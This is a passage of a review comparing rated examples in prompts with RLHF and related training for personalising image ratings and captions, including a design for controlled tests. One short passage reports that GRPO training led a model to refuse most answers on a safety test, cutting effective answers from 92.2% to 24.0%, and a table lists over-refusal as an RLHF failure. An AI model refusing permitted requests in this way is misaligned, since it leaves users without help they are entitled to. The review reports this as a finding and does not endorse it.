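People disagree more about artworks. Without ratings in the prompt, the models' correlations were only 0.098 to 0.233, and with ten they were 0.127 to 0.264. The linear fit reached 0.390 to 0.409 with ten ratings and 0.568 to 0.573 with 100. Using average ratings in place of the person's own gave only 0.413 to 0.420, so here the fit did pick up individual taste.

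### Why the prompt did so badly

The few-shot averages in the table overstate how well the models did. With ten ratings in the prompt, Qwen3-VL 4B gave all 50 held-out photographs the same score for 153 of the 200 people. A Spearman correlation is undefined when every prediction is the same, so Ryu and Yanaka left those people out, and the 0.197 in the table covers only the other 47. Counting the missing people as zero would lower the average to about 0.05. For Gemma 3 4B, which gave constant scores for 94 people, it would fall from 0.241 to about 0.13. None of the models gave constant scores when the prompt contained no ratings.

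The ratings did have some effect, though. Ryu and Yanaka also report R², which measures how close the predicted scores are to the real ones. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always giving the person's average, and negative for anything worse. Ten ratings in the prompt improved R² on photographs for three of the five models, including Gemma 3 12B, for which it rose from −1.879 to −0.185. These three models apparently learned roughly how high the person's scores run, but not which pictures the person prefers.

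The answer format may have made this worse. The prompt asked for only a number from 1 to 5. Suppose a model gives one photograph a 60% chance of a 3 and a 40% chance of a 4, and another a 60% chance of a 3 and a 40% chance of a 2. It answers "3" for both, and the difference is lost. Averaging the scores, weighted by probability, would give 3.4 and 2.6.

In *Undertone*, Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim (2026) compared these two ways of reading a model's opinion. They asked six open models to rate photographs from 1 to 10 without any examples, and checked the scores against the average ratings in two collections. The probability-weighted score did better than the plain answer for every model on both collections. Many commercial services don't show these probabilities, so a user could instead ask for a score out of 100, or ask which of two pictures the person would prefer, although neither study tested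 these alternatives with ratings in the prompt.

The gap on artworks is too large for format to be the whole explanation. From the same ten ratings, the linear fit got about 0.4 and the prompt at best 0.264. The models' hidden states evidently contain information about the pictures that is relevant to a person's taste, but the models mostly fail to connect it with the ratings in the prompt. Ryu and Yanaka caution, however, that a regression can extract information from a hidden state that the model never uses when it writes an answer.

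### Starting from other people's taste

We can learn little about a person's judgements from ten rated pictures, so Undertone uses ratings from hundreds of other people as a starting point. It describes each picture with 390 numbers, taken from the scores and hidden states of the six models and from three image encoders, plus a constant. It then fits a set of weights for each of the other raters (219 in the main test on photographs).

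The average of those weights, μ, predicts what people in general will like. Their spread, Σ, records how people differ. For a new person, the estimated weights are

ŵ = (Σ⁻¹ + XᵀX/σ²)⁻¹ (Σ⁻¹μ + Xᵀy/σ²),

where *X* holds the numbers for the pictures this person has rated, *y* holds the ratings, and σ² is the noise variance, which measures how much ratings scatter around a fitted prediction. With no ratings, the formula returns μ.

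An invented example with one number per picture shows how it works. Suppose the number is how colourful the picture is, with 0 for average. Across the other raters, the weight on colour averages 0.6 and has a variance of 0.04, so about two thirds of people fall between 0.4 and 0.8. The new person's ratings, fitted on their own, give a weight of 1.0. The noise variance is 0.5, and the squared colour values of the rated pictures add up to 10, as they might for ten typical pictures. The other raters then count for 1/0.04 = 25 and the person's ratings for 10/0.5 = 20, and the estimate is

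(25 × 0.6 + 20 × 1.0) / (25 + 20) = 0.78.

With about a hundred pictures, the squares add up to 100, the person's ratings have a weight of 200, and the estimate rises to 0.96. The spread among other raters matters as much as the number of ratings. If the variance among other raters were 0.25 instead of 0.04, their ratings would have a weight of only 4, and the first ten pictures would bring the estimate to 0.93.

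With 390 numbers, Σ also records which tastes go together. If people who like strong colours also tend to like abstract shapes, a high rating for a colourful picture raises the weight on both. Ten ratings can help choose among tastes that other people have, though they are too few to learn a whole taste from scratch.

The table gives the average Spearman correlations. The last two columns use the same 390 numbers but only the new person's ratings.

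| Test | No ratings | 10 ratings | 100 ratings | 10, without other raters | 100, without other raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 200 people | 0.640 | 0.648 | 0.676 | 0.325 | 0.606 |
| Photographs, the 50 people who agree least with the crowd | 0.457 | 0.473 | 0.524 | 0.246 | 0.464 |
| Artworks, 200 people | 0.421 | 0.532 | 0.627 | 0.265 | 0.554 |

On photographs, Undertone did better without any of the person's ratings than any of Ryu and Yanaka's methods did with 100. Ten of the person's ratings added only 0.008. For most people, rating ten photographs is hardly worth the trouble if a good prediction of the average opinion is available. On artworks, ten ratings added 0.111 and a hundred added 0.206. Another rater's scores for the same photographs worked less well, so the gain depends on whose ratings are used.

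Networks trained specifically on PARA still do better on PARA's original test, where the best result with 100 ratings is 0.739 and Undertone's is 0.678. But they generalize poorly. One of them, PIAA-ICI, scored only 0.206 on artworks in Ryu and Yanaka's tests, even after training on 100 of each person's ratings there.

Undertone needs ratings of similar pictures from many other people and access to the models' hidden states. It also pulls everyone towards the majority, which, as Jadhav and colleagues point out, serves people with unusual tastes worst. Someone using a commercial model could borrow part of the idea by writing the average score beside each of the person's own, for example "most people gave this 4, she gave it 2". The prompt would then show where she differs from the crowd, which the model can't predict. This is untested here, but easy to try.

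Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PreferThinker*, also learn from many users first, but they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to describe each user's taste in words. The model writes a profile from pictures that the user liked and disliked, then scores two new pictures against it. The profile covers art style, colour, detail, medium and saturation, the five elements that 100 participants most often chose as important from a list of 15.

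The training data, however, came from 80,000 simulated users. A program assigned each one a profile, and an image generator made pictures to match. A real person may like a picture because it reminds them of home, and a reason like that is much harder to infer than five settings chosen by a program. A written profile is still appealing because the person can read and correct it, as with the rules that Krishnan and colleagues derived from preference pairs.

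### Eight examples for a judge

Predicting a score is one way to use a model as a stand-in for a person. Another is to show it two answers and ask which is better. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) tested two open models of 7 billion parameters as judges of this kind, both with no examples and with eight examples of correct choices in the prompt. It also tested a method called activation steering. The table shows how often each model picked the better answer:

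| Model | Comparisons | No examples | Eight in the prompt | Steering, up to 130 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | With images | 48.0% | 51.6% | 53.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Text only | 57.9% | 50.7% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | With images | 66.9% | 66.0% | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Text only | 72.0% | 74.6% | 77.2% |

Eight examples helped in two cases and hurt in the other two. With images, LLaVA-OneVision was no better than chance (50%) before it saw the examples and barely better afterwards. The improvement came largely from safety questions, where its accuracy rose from 4.9% to 38.1%, still below chance. On text, the examples lowered its accuracy to chance, with accuracy on everyday chat falling from 82.9% to 43.4%.

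Steering uses the examples without putting them in the prompt or changing the model's weights. A program runs the model on each example and records the output of its attention heads, the units that select information from earlier tokens. It averages those outputs over the examples and searches for the heads that matter most for the task. To judge a new answer, the program asks the model whether the answer meets the standard, inserts the averages at those heads, and records the probability that the model will answer "Yes".

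Steering did better than examples in the prompt in all four rows. It used many more examples, but that probably isn't the main reason, because Qwen2.5-VL steered with only 12 examples still reached 76.1% on text, compared with 74.6% with eight examples in the prompt. Like the linear fit, this suggests that a frozen model can contain the information needed for a judgement and still make poor use of examples in its prompt. The evidence is less direct for personal taste, because these tests measure standards that people largely share, such as whether an answer is correct or safe.

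### The pull of what a model already believes

Examples may also have little effect on a model that already strongly favours certain answers. Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues studied this in *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) by having models name the emotions in social media posts, a task on which people often disagree.

To find out what a model would answer by itself, the team gave it example posts with random labels. These examples showed the task and the format but not how the annotators link posts to emotions. The team then gave the model examples with the annotators' real labels and checked whether its new answers were closer to the annotators' labels or to its earlier answers. If they were closer to its earlier answers, its prior beliefs had outweighed the examples.

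The larger models tended to stick to their earlier answers despite the examples. This tendency was very strong in GPT-3.5, and stronger in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than in the 13-billion-parameter version. On one of the two collections of posts, GPT-3.5 stayed closer to its earlier answers than to the annotators' labels, even with 85 examples chosen for their similarity to the new post. When the team replaced the annotators' labels with the model's own earlier answers and scored it against those, its performance nearly doubled, which shows that it could follow a pattern in the examples when the pattern matched those answers.

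A much smaller model trained on the annotators' labels did better than all the language models, by more than 50% on one collection, so the labels weren't too erratic to learn.

These models are old, and the task had no images. The finding that larger models do worse also conflicts with newer work by Wang and colleagues on odd pictures, in which the larger models gained most from examples where their usual answer was wrong. Models may have improved since 2024. The results may also differ because a model can check an odd picture again but can't check an annotator's reading of a post. If that is the reason, a model's own opinion will be hardest to shift on matters of personal taste.

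### Larger models, and people

Most of these results come from small models, and a model of 2 to 12 billion parameters may fail to use ratings that a leading commercial model would use well.

*AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) included such models in a study of 30 people in their twenties. Each person rated 300 photographs from PARA, 45 of which served as the test. Six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each saw 12 of a person's ratings and predicted the rest. All six now have successors, but they were far more capable than the open models above.

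The participants also tried to predict one another's ratings. Each studied 255 ratings by an anonymous stranger, along with notes from an interview about that stranger's tastes, and then guessed the 45 test ratings. They did worse than every model. Their errors leaned towards their own ratings, so their own tastes evidently biased their guesses.

Abe and colleagues compared eight automatic predictors, and most of them also did better than the average rating of the other 29 participants. The eight were six commercial models, a specially trained network and the team's own system, so at least three of the commercial models must have beaten the average. This is a better result than any Ryu and Yanaka found for ratings in a prompt, and it suggests that the reply has some merit.

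But the two studies measure different things. Abe and colleagues used the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the predicted and true ratings. A model can beat the group's average on that measure just by predicting lower ratings for a harsh rater, and 12 ratings are enough to show that someone is harsh. Lowering every prediction by the same amount doesn't improve a Spearman correlation, which depends only on rank order. The main comparison also doesn't include the same models without the ratings, so we can't tell how much the ratings helped.

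Newer and larger models aren't always better at this either. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash. In figures that Jadhav and colleagues quote from other work, GPT-5's scores without examples correlated at 0.735 with the average ratings in PARA, while their six small open models together reached 0.835.

The best predictor in the study by Abe and colleagues was their own system, which asks a person 35 questions about their tastes, turns the answers and 255 ratings into a list of features, and trains a small prediction model on them. Its average error was 0.549 points on the five-point scale, only about 2% lower than the 0.561 of an image network trained on the ratings without the interview. For photographs that a person had rated 5, the error was 21% lower. Interviews may therefore be most useful for learning what a person loves.

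More than two weeks later, the participants rated the 45 test photographs again. Their new ratings were further from their original ones than the system's predictions were. Random variation in the ratings could explain this, even if the system doesn't know people better than they know themselves. Suppose a person has a stable taste and each rating strays from it a little at random. Two ratings of the same photograph differ because both stray. A prediction that matched the stable taste exactly would miss only by the error in one rating, so its average error would be about 29% smaller than the average difference between the two ratings. No predictor can remove that remaining error, so even a model that had learned someone's taste perfectly wouldn't reach a correlation of 1 with their ratings.

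## How this relates to reinforcement learning from human feedback

The models in Ryu and Yanaka's study learned very little about a person's taste from ten ratings in a prompt. Yet AI companies routinely train models on people's judgements with RLHF, which uses the same kind of data to change the model's weights. RLHF also has a precisely defined goal, so we can calculate how people's ratings should change a model's behaviour and compare that with the effect of putting ratings in a prompt.

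### The goal of RLHF

Take one photograph and one request. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes caption y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward model's score for that caption. RLHF looks for the probabilities π that maximise

(expected reward) − β × (divergence from the starting model),

or, written out,

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if training changes nothing and grows as the model moves away from its starting behaviour. The number β sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence. Without this penalty, the model would put all its probability on the caption with the highest score, even if that score came from a mistake in the reward model.

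The optimum takes only a few steps to derive. Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

−β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The terms π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities yet. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The distribution π* gives each caption its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), divided by Z, the sum of these products over all captions. The objective then equals β log Z minus β times the divergence of π from π*. Training can't change the first term, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) sets out the same result for vision-language models, with the image as an extra input.

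Suppose a model can write only two captions, "A happy fisherman" with probability 0.6 and "An old man mends a net" with probability 0.4. The reward model scores them 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. The multipliers are exp(0) = 1 and exp(2) = 7.39, which give 0.6 and 2.96. Their total is 3.56, so the optimal probabilities are 0.17 and 0.83. The objective rises from 0.40 to 0.63. If the model always wrote the second caption, the objective would be 0.54, because the divergence penalty would increase by more than the reward.

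### The reward that a prompt implies

The formula for the optimum also works backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z.

The last term is the same for every caption, so it cancels when we compare two of them. We can therefore calculate the difference in reward between two captions from their probabilities before and after training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the training method that Krishnan and colleagues used for comparison, uses this relation to learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

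Song, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Instantly Learning Preference Alignment via In-context DPO*, applied it to prompts. Their method, ICDPO, treats the model with examples in its prompt as if it were the trained model, and the same model without them as the starting model. The score of an answer is

log π(answer with examples) − log π(answer without examples).

Suppose some rated examples in the prompt change the probabilities of the two captions from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5 each. The log-probability of the second caption rises by log(0.5/0.4) = 0.22, and that of the first falls by log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18. With β at 0.5, the implied reward gap is 0.5 × (0.22 + 0.18) = 0.20. The raters' gap was 1, so the prompt has moved the model in the right direction, but only about a fifth as far as it should.

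ICDPO partly makes up for this by selecting among answers. The model writes several candidates with the examples in its prompt, a program calculates each one's score, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Whenever both captions are among the candidates, the second one is selected, although the prompt alone produces it only half the time. Selection only requires the ranking to be right, so it works even if the implied rewards are far too small.

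A refined version scores an answer by its log-probability after examples that people chose minus its log-probability after examples that they rejected. This gives captions rated 2 a clear use, because how far to avoid them is no longer left to the model. Both versions require access to the model's probabilities.

Song and colleagues tested ICDPO on text, with three small models that had no training as assistants. A reward model scored the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness:

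| Method | LLaMA 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −36.5 | −30.7 | −11.8 |
| Examples only | 18.1 | 57.0 | 63.7 |
| ICDPO | 25.6 | 62.3 | 68.8 |
| ICDPO, refined score and similar examples | 51.6 | 69.7 | 73.6 |
| DPO training | 43.0 | 68.3 | 69.3 |

With just two examples, the full method did better than DPO on all three models, though Song and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may not be entirely fair. A more serious problem is that Llama 2 Chat, which had already gone through RLHF, wrote the examples. When the team instead took examples from the human preference data, ICDPO scored −20.0, −16.1 and −12.4, which for Mistral is no better than using no examples. Much of the gain therefore came from imitating an RLHF-trained model.

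### Where the analogy stops

Any change in a model's probabilities, even an unwanted one, implies some reward. If the well-rated examples happen to be long, the model may write longer captions, and the implied reward will then favour length. RLHF repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the probabilities closer to the optimum for the raters' reward, but prompting with examples has no equivalent step. ICDPO assumes that the model with examples is already the optimum.

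The size of the implied reward also depends on β, which a prompt doesn't have. If β were about 2.5 instead of 0.5, the shift to 0.5 and 0.5 would imply a reward gap of 1. So with two captions, any prompt that shifts the probabilities in the right direction looks like RLHF with a larger β. With three or more, the prompt can also rank the captions in the wrong order, which no value of β can fix.

RLHF guarantees only that the optimal policy fits the reward model, which is an estimate of what people want. In practice, training only approximates that policy.

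RLHF is weaker than a prompt at producing answers that the model would almost never write, because it multiplies their starting probabilities. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.5, the multiplier is at most 7.4, so an answer with a probability of one in a million stays below eight in a million. Yang and colleagues note that, in general, this objective can't teach a model an answer whose starting probability is practically zero. A prompt that contains the sentence "He is mending a net" can make such an answer almost certain.

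### When each method makes sense

| | RLHF | Ratings in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Usually thousands of judgements | A few to a few dozen rated examples |
| Cost per request | No examples to process | About 10,400 tokens for eight full-size photographs |
| Persistence | Until someone trains the model again | Only while the examples are in the context window |
| Changing the standard | New judgements and another training run | Editing the prompt |
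| Access to weights | Needed | Not needed |
| Typical failures | Exploiting the reward model, refusing too much | Ignoring scores, copying examples, giving in to wrong feedback |

Training is the better choice for a company that wants to apply one standard to everyone. Including eight rated photographs in every prompt would add more than 10 billion tokens over a million requests. Training avoids these extra tokens and can use far more judgements than fit in a prompt. It may also make better use of small amounts of data, as LoRA did with ten ratings of photographs in Ryu and Yanaka's study.

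Prompting suits someone who has 20 ratings, uses a commercial model and may change their standard next week. If an example is misleading, the user can delete it without changing anyone else's captions. Each request also costs less if the provider stores the processed examples and reuses them. As Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) note in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, this works only if the examples stay the same, so choosing new examples for each photograph loses the saving.

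### What training on human feedback has achieved with images

Early multimodal work concentrated on hallucinations, or invented details. For *RLHF-V* (2023), people corrected a model's descriptions segment by segment, and training focused on the corrected segments, which gave a much more precise signal than a verdict on a whole caption. The project reported the best trustworthiness at the time, especially in long answers. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025) lists 1,400 examples in the RLHF-V dataset, while *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023) lists 5,700, perhaps counting a later release. Either count is small compared with the 10,000 used by LLaVA-RLHF, a project from the same period in which people chose between pairs of answers.

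In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected 120,000 human comparisons covering images, video and safety, and gave more weight in training to those with the clearest reward signal. After this training, LLaVA-OneVision 7B improved by 19.5% in conversation and 60% in safety.

*Beyond Reward Scoring* (Zou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents PrefMind, a newer method that trains two copies of a model together on human preference pairs. One copy, the critic, explains which of two answers is better. The other, the generator, reads the explanation, makes its own choice and replies, and the critic then reconsiders. Both earn rewards for agreeing with the human label. If the generator and the critic, after reconsidering, both choose correctly, the generator writes an improved version of the preferred answer. It earns a further reward if the critic judges the new version better.

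Zou and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL on 39,369 pairs and ran standard methods on the same data. PPO and GRPO are the usual reinforcement-learning algorithms for training against a reward model, and MM-DPO is the algorithm from the MM-RLHF project. The table shows the change in the average score over eight measures:

| Method | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +3.4 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
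| PPO | +2.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 |
| GRPO | +4.3 | −0.4 | −1.7 |
| MM-DPO | −0.3 | −3.6 | +0.7 |
| PrefMind | +2.4 | +2.4 | +3.5 |

These gains are modest for almost 40,000 human judgements, probably in part because Qwen3-VL-Instruct had already learned to follow instructions and had less room to improve than the models of 2023. The starting scores were 56.9, 70.9 and 72.9, and nearly half of PrefMind's gain at 8B comes from a single safety test. MM-DPO's weak results also suggest that the 120,000 comparisons mattered at least as much to MM-RLHF's success as the algorithm did, although a rival team ran this version of MM-DPO.

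GRPO shows how RLHF can go wrong. On a test of risks that arise from combining a picture with a text, it raised the 4B model's safety score from 43.7 to 70.7, but the share of effective answers fell from 92.2% to 24.0%, apparently because the model had learned to refuse. GRPO and PPO also made the 4B model a better judge of answers than PrefMind did, but they improved its own answers less. In training as well as in prompting, learning which answer people prefer is separate from learning to write one.

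### DRESS, a model trained to use comments

DRESS, which Chen and colleagues presented in 2023 and published at a conference in 2024, is the closest early attempt to train a vision-language model for in-context feedback. GPT-4, rather than people, supplied all of its training feedback, in the form of scores and comments for 33,000 items. GPT-4 worked from human-written captions, the labelled positions of objects and a reference answer, without access to the images. People only checked a sample of the feedback. Three annotators rated 300 items, and their scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with GPT-4's.

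For each answer, GPT-4 gave a reason, a score from 1 to 4 and a suggestion. A second step shortened the reason to a critique of five to seven words. The team turned the score into a word, from "bad" to "excellent", and trained the model to produce the answer when given that word and the critique. So the model learned what both good and bad answers look like. After training, the prompt specified an "excellent" answer.

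To teach the model to revise its answers, the team showed it its weaker ones with GPT-4's suggestions, had it try again, and asked GPT-4 to judge the new attempts. Failed revisions stayed in the training data with critiques attached. Each conversation had up to four turns and ended with the reference answer.

On questions about images, the average score was 70.1 out of 100 without the feedback training, 71.6 with training on scores but no critiques, and 74.4 with all the feedback. Critiques added more than scores did. Leaving out the suggestions lowered the average by only about one point, but the test didn't involve revising answers. GPT-4 also graded the test, and may have favoured a model trained on GPT-4's feedback.

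In a separate test of conversation, DRESS kept improving its answers over four turns, while the other models couldn't use the feedback. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played the user and could see the reference answers, so their comments may have been more accurate than a real person's and revealed more of the answer. DRESS shows that training can make a model better at using comments, but it provides little evidence of how the model would respond to vague or mistaken comments from people.

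### Whether prompting can replace alignment training

DRESS uses training to make prompting work better. Lin and colleagues asked whether a good prompt could make such training unnecessary. They studied text-only base models, which have learned to continue text but not to act as assistants.

In one study, researchers had an assistant model answer 1,000 requests. At each step, they gave a base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the assistant's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the tokens it ranked lower concerned style or safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot". The researchers concluded that alignment training mainly teaches a model how to present knowledge it already has.

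A research team wrote URIAL, a prompt containing some rules and three example answers in the style of an assistant. On the team's own test, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat, the second of which had gone through RLHF. *Tuning-Free Alignment Methods* (2023), the team's project page, adds cases in which training may have made models forget knowledge or become oversensitive.

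The token counts are weaker evidence than they look. The base model always had the beginning of the assistant's answer as context, so the hardest choices had already been made. A few tokens can also determine the whole answer, since a reply that starts with "I cannot" continues very differently from one that starts with "Here".

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers to a question and a follow-up from 1 to 10. "Trained" in this table means the official assistant version of each model:

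| Model | First question, URIAL | First question, trained | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL still performed well on the first question with two models that Lin and colleagues had also used, but not with the stronger ones. Part of its success came from the decoding settings. With the team's setting, which always picks the most probable token, a newer version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 without examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

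Results on follow-up questions were much worse, probably because the examples showed only single questions. Adding three examples with follow-ups raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 5.31 to 6.71, more than half of the way to the trained version's 7.73. Adding more single-question examples stopped helping after about 10 to 30.

On first questions, Mistral 7B did about equally well whether up to 50 examples were put in the prompt or used for training. Llama 3.1 8B did better with prompting for 3 to 30 examples, and training needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best result from prompting. But both models handled follow-up questions better with training than with prompting. The training used example answers and no preferences, so these results don't establish how prompting compares with RLHF on the same ratings.

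Zhao and colleagues also moved each answer in a six-example prompt to the wrong question, and Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 7.81 to 2.13, far below the 6.25 it reached without examples. Mismatched examples do little harm in some classification tasks, but for open-ended writing they can be worse than no examples. In a multimodal prompt with rated examples, the equivalent mistake is putting a caption beside the wrong photograph.

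Later work has improved the prompts but hasn't settled the dispute. On a set of general requests, ICDPO with Mistral won 26.5% of comparisons, compared with 21.9% for URIAL, and the rules that Krishnan and colleagues derived from 20 preferences often beat DPO. On the evidence so far, prompting can replace a small amount of training in style and format, but not the full training behind a good assistant. Most users don't have to choose between prompting and full training, because their models have already had that training and their rated examples only need to add a personal standard.

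### Ways to combine the two

The simplest way to combine in-context feedback with RLHF is to save every revision for later training. If a person corrects "A happy fisherman repairs his boat" to "An old man mends a net", the correction becomes the preferred caption in a pair and the original becomes the rejected one. DPO then trains the model to make the preferred caption more likely relative to the rejected one.

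The starting model might hardly ever have written the corrected caption, which is a problem because DPO gives less weight to a pair as the implied reward gap between its two captions grows. Suppose β is 0.5 and one update raises the corrected caption's probability from one in a billion to one in a million. If the rejected caption's probability stays the same, the implied gap grows by 0.5 × log(1,000) = 3.5, and the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.03. The pair then has little effect on training, even though the model still almost never writes the corrected caption.

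Yang and colleagues solve this by first training the model to imitate the corrections, so that it becomes likely to write them, and then running DPO. GPT-4V made the corrections, changing as little as possible. The method also compares how likely the model is to write the good caption when given the real image and when given a distorted one, so that it learns to use the image. With 4,800 items, the method cut the hallucination rate of LLaVA-1.5 7B by 13.3% on one benchmark and 5.4% on another relative to the best earlier method, which used 16,000. Human rewrites like those Berger and colleagues collected could serve the same purpose as GPT-4V's corrections.

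Another option is context distillation, which trains a model to act as if the prompt were present. The same model serves as the teacher, with the rated examples in its prompt, and as the student, with only the new photograph and the request. Training brings the student's probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's. Askell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021 and found that the trained model matched the behaviour the prompt produced, according to *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026).

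Either the teacher or the student can write the practice texts. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) calls the method off-policy if the teacher writes them and on-policy if the student does. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) favours the student, because a student that has practised only on the teacher's texts hasn't learned to recover from its own mistakes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which the teacher also receives feedback on the student's finished attempt. A comment such as "He is mending a net, not a boat" then changes how the teacher scores each word of the failed caption.

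Written comments can also serve as training data for a reward model. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, training a small grader this way closed about 80% of the gap to an expert grader (also a language model), compared with about a third when the feedback was only in the prompt. Training on the comments alone worked as well as training on both comments and scores.

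Distillation makes a prompt's effect more permanent and reduces the compute needed to produce it, but doesn't make it more accurate. If the examples move the two captions' probabilities only to 0.5 and 0.5, the student learns those values, even though the raters' rewards imply 0.17 and 0.83. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) also warns that a bigger difference between teacher and student doesn't necessarily make training more useful. A prompt that makes the model rate every photograph 3 would change its behaviour a lot, and distillation would train that mistake into the weights.

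## Testing whether the ratings made the difference

It's worth testing whether the ratings help before spending an evening rating captions or training a prompt's effect into a model's weights. A revised caption can be better because the model had a second attempt or because the instructions were clearer, and it can score higher because the rater was more lenient that day. Comparing scores before and after revision, as Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues did, can't separate these causes from the effect of the ratings.

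### Five conditions

Suppose someone has rated a set of captions and wants to know whether the ratings improve the model's revisions. They keep the model, photographs and instructions the same and compare five conditions:

1. **No revision.** The original captions stay as they are.
2. **Revision without ratings.** The model receives the photographs and the old captions, and the user asks for better ones.
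3. **Revision with the true ratings.** The prompt also contains the person's scores.
4. **Revision with shuffled ratings.** The prompt contains the same scores, attached to the wrong captions.
5. **Revision with another person's ratings.** Someone else has scored the same captions.

The person then rates the captions from all five conditions. Here are some invented averages:

| Condition | Average rating |
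|---|---|
| No revision | 3.2 |
| Revision without ratings | 3.6 |
| True ratings | 3.9 |
| Shuffled ratings | 3.6 |
| Another person's ratings | 3.8 |

The captions improved by 0.7 in total, 0.4 without any ratings and another 0.3 with the true ratings. Shuffled ratings added nothing, so the 0.3 depends on which caption had which score, not just on having numbers in the prompt. Another person's ratings added 0.2, which suggests that most of the ratings' benefit came from a standard the two people share and only 0.1 from this person's own taste.

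The condition without ratings is needed even when there is a shuffled one. If the shuffled average had been 3.3, the average with true ratings would have been 0.6 higher, but half of that gap would have come from the wrong scores lowering the shuffled average.

Shuffling is also a weak test when the scores hardly vary. If 14 of 16 captions score 4, a shuffle changes at most four scores. Reversing the scale, so that a 5 becomes a 1, is a harsher test, and a model that uses the scores should then write worse captions. For questions with a right answer, blind guessing among the remaining options is another baseline.

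### Someone else's ratings

Jadhav and colleagues ran a control of this kind on Undertone, their method for predicting a person's ratings of pictures. They replaced the person's 100 ratings with other people's ratings of the same photographs, picking a rater at random for each photograph. The Spearman correlation was 0.051 higher with the person's own ratings than with these replacements, and 0.038 higher than with the photographs' average ratings.

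Undertone's correlation was 0.676 when it was given the person's own 100 ratings, so it must have been about 0.625 with the random raters' ratings and 0.638 with the averages. With no ratings from the person, it was 0.640. Other people's ratings therefore did not help, and the small gain from the person's own ratings came from that person's taste.

The result doesn't carry over directly to prompting, because Undertone fits an equation to the ratings. The replacement ratings also mixed many people's opinions, which probably made them noisier than any one person's. A better control for a prompt is one other person's full set of ratings, ideally adjusted to the same average and spread as the first person's. Without that adjustment, the true ratings may do better only because they show the model how high the first person's scores usually run.

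### Held-out items and blind raters

Revisions of rated captions can't show whether the model learned a standard, so the test also needs held-out photographs, which have no earlier caption to revise. The model writes a caption for each one after reading the old examples with true scores, no scores, shuffled scores or someone else's scores. The baseline is a caption written with no examples.

The photographs should be split between the prompt and the test by subject. If one photograph of the fisherman is in the prompt and another from the same afternoon is in the test, the model can reuse the first caption. Anyone who tries several versions of the prompt should also choose between them on one set of photographs and run the final test on another.

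Raters shouldn't know which condition produced a caption, so the experimenter should remove phrases that reveal a revision, such as "I have now corrected the boat", and shuffle the captions from all conditions together. Raters should also rate the original captions again in the same batch. If those captions were chosen for revision because of their low scores, some of the scores were low by chance, and a second rating would tend to be higher even if nobody changed a word, an effect called regression to the mean.

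If the test concerns a shared standard, at least two of the people who share it should rate some of the same captions. The percentage of identical scores can be misleading, because two raters who each assign a score of 4 to a random 80% of captions will agree on at least 64% of them on average. A Spearman correlation between their scores is more informative. If the test concerns one person's taste, that person should rate some captions twice to show how much their scores vary.

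Caption length needs a separate check. If the model writes longer captions when the prompt contains ratings, and raters like long captions, the ratings may seem to work even if they only made the captions longer. A word limit for every condition removes this difference. But if the person does prefer longer captions, the model should learn that preference, and a limit would hide its success. It seems best to report word counts for each condition, then compare captions of similar length as a second analysis.

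### How many ratings the test needs

In the Autodesk study, average accuracy rose from 3.98 ± 0.80 to 4.10 ± 0.75. If the ± figures are standard deviations, dividing the gain by the typical spread gives the standardised effect:

*d* = 0.12 / √((0.80² + 0.75²)/2) = 0.12 / 0.775 ≈ 0.15.

The usual aim is 80% power at the 5% level. This means an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. The number of independent ratings needed in each condition is

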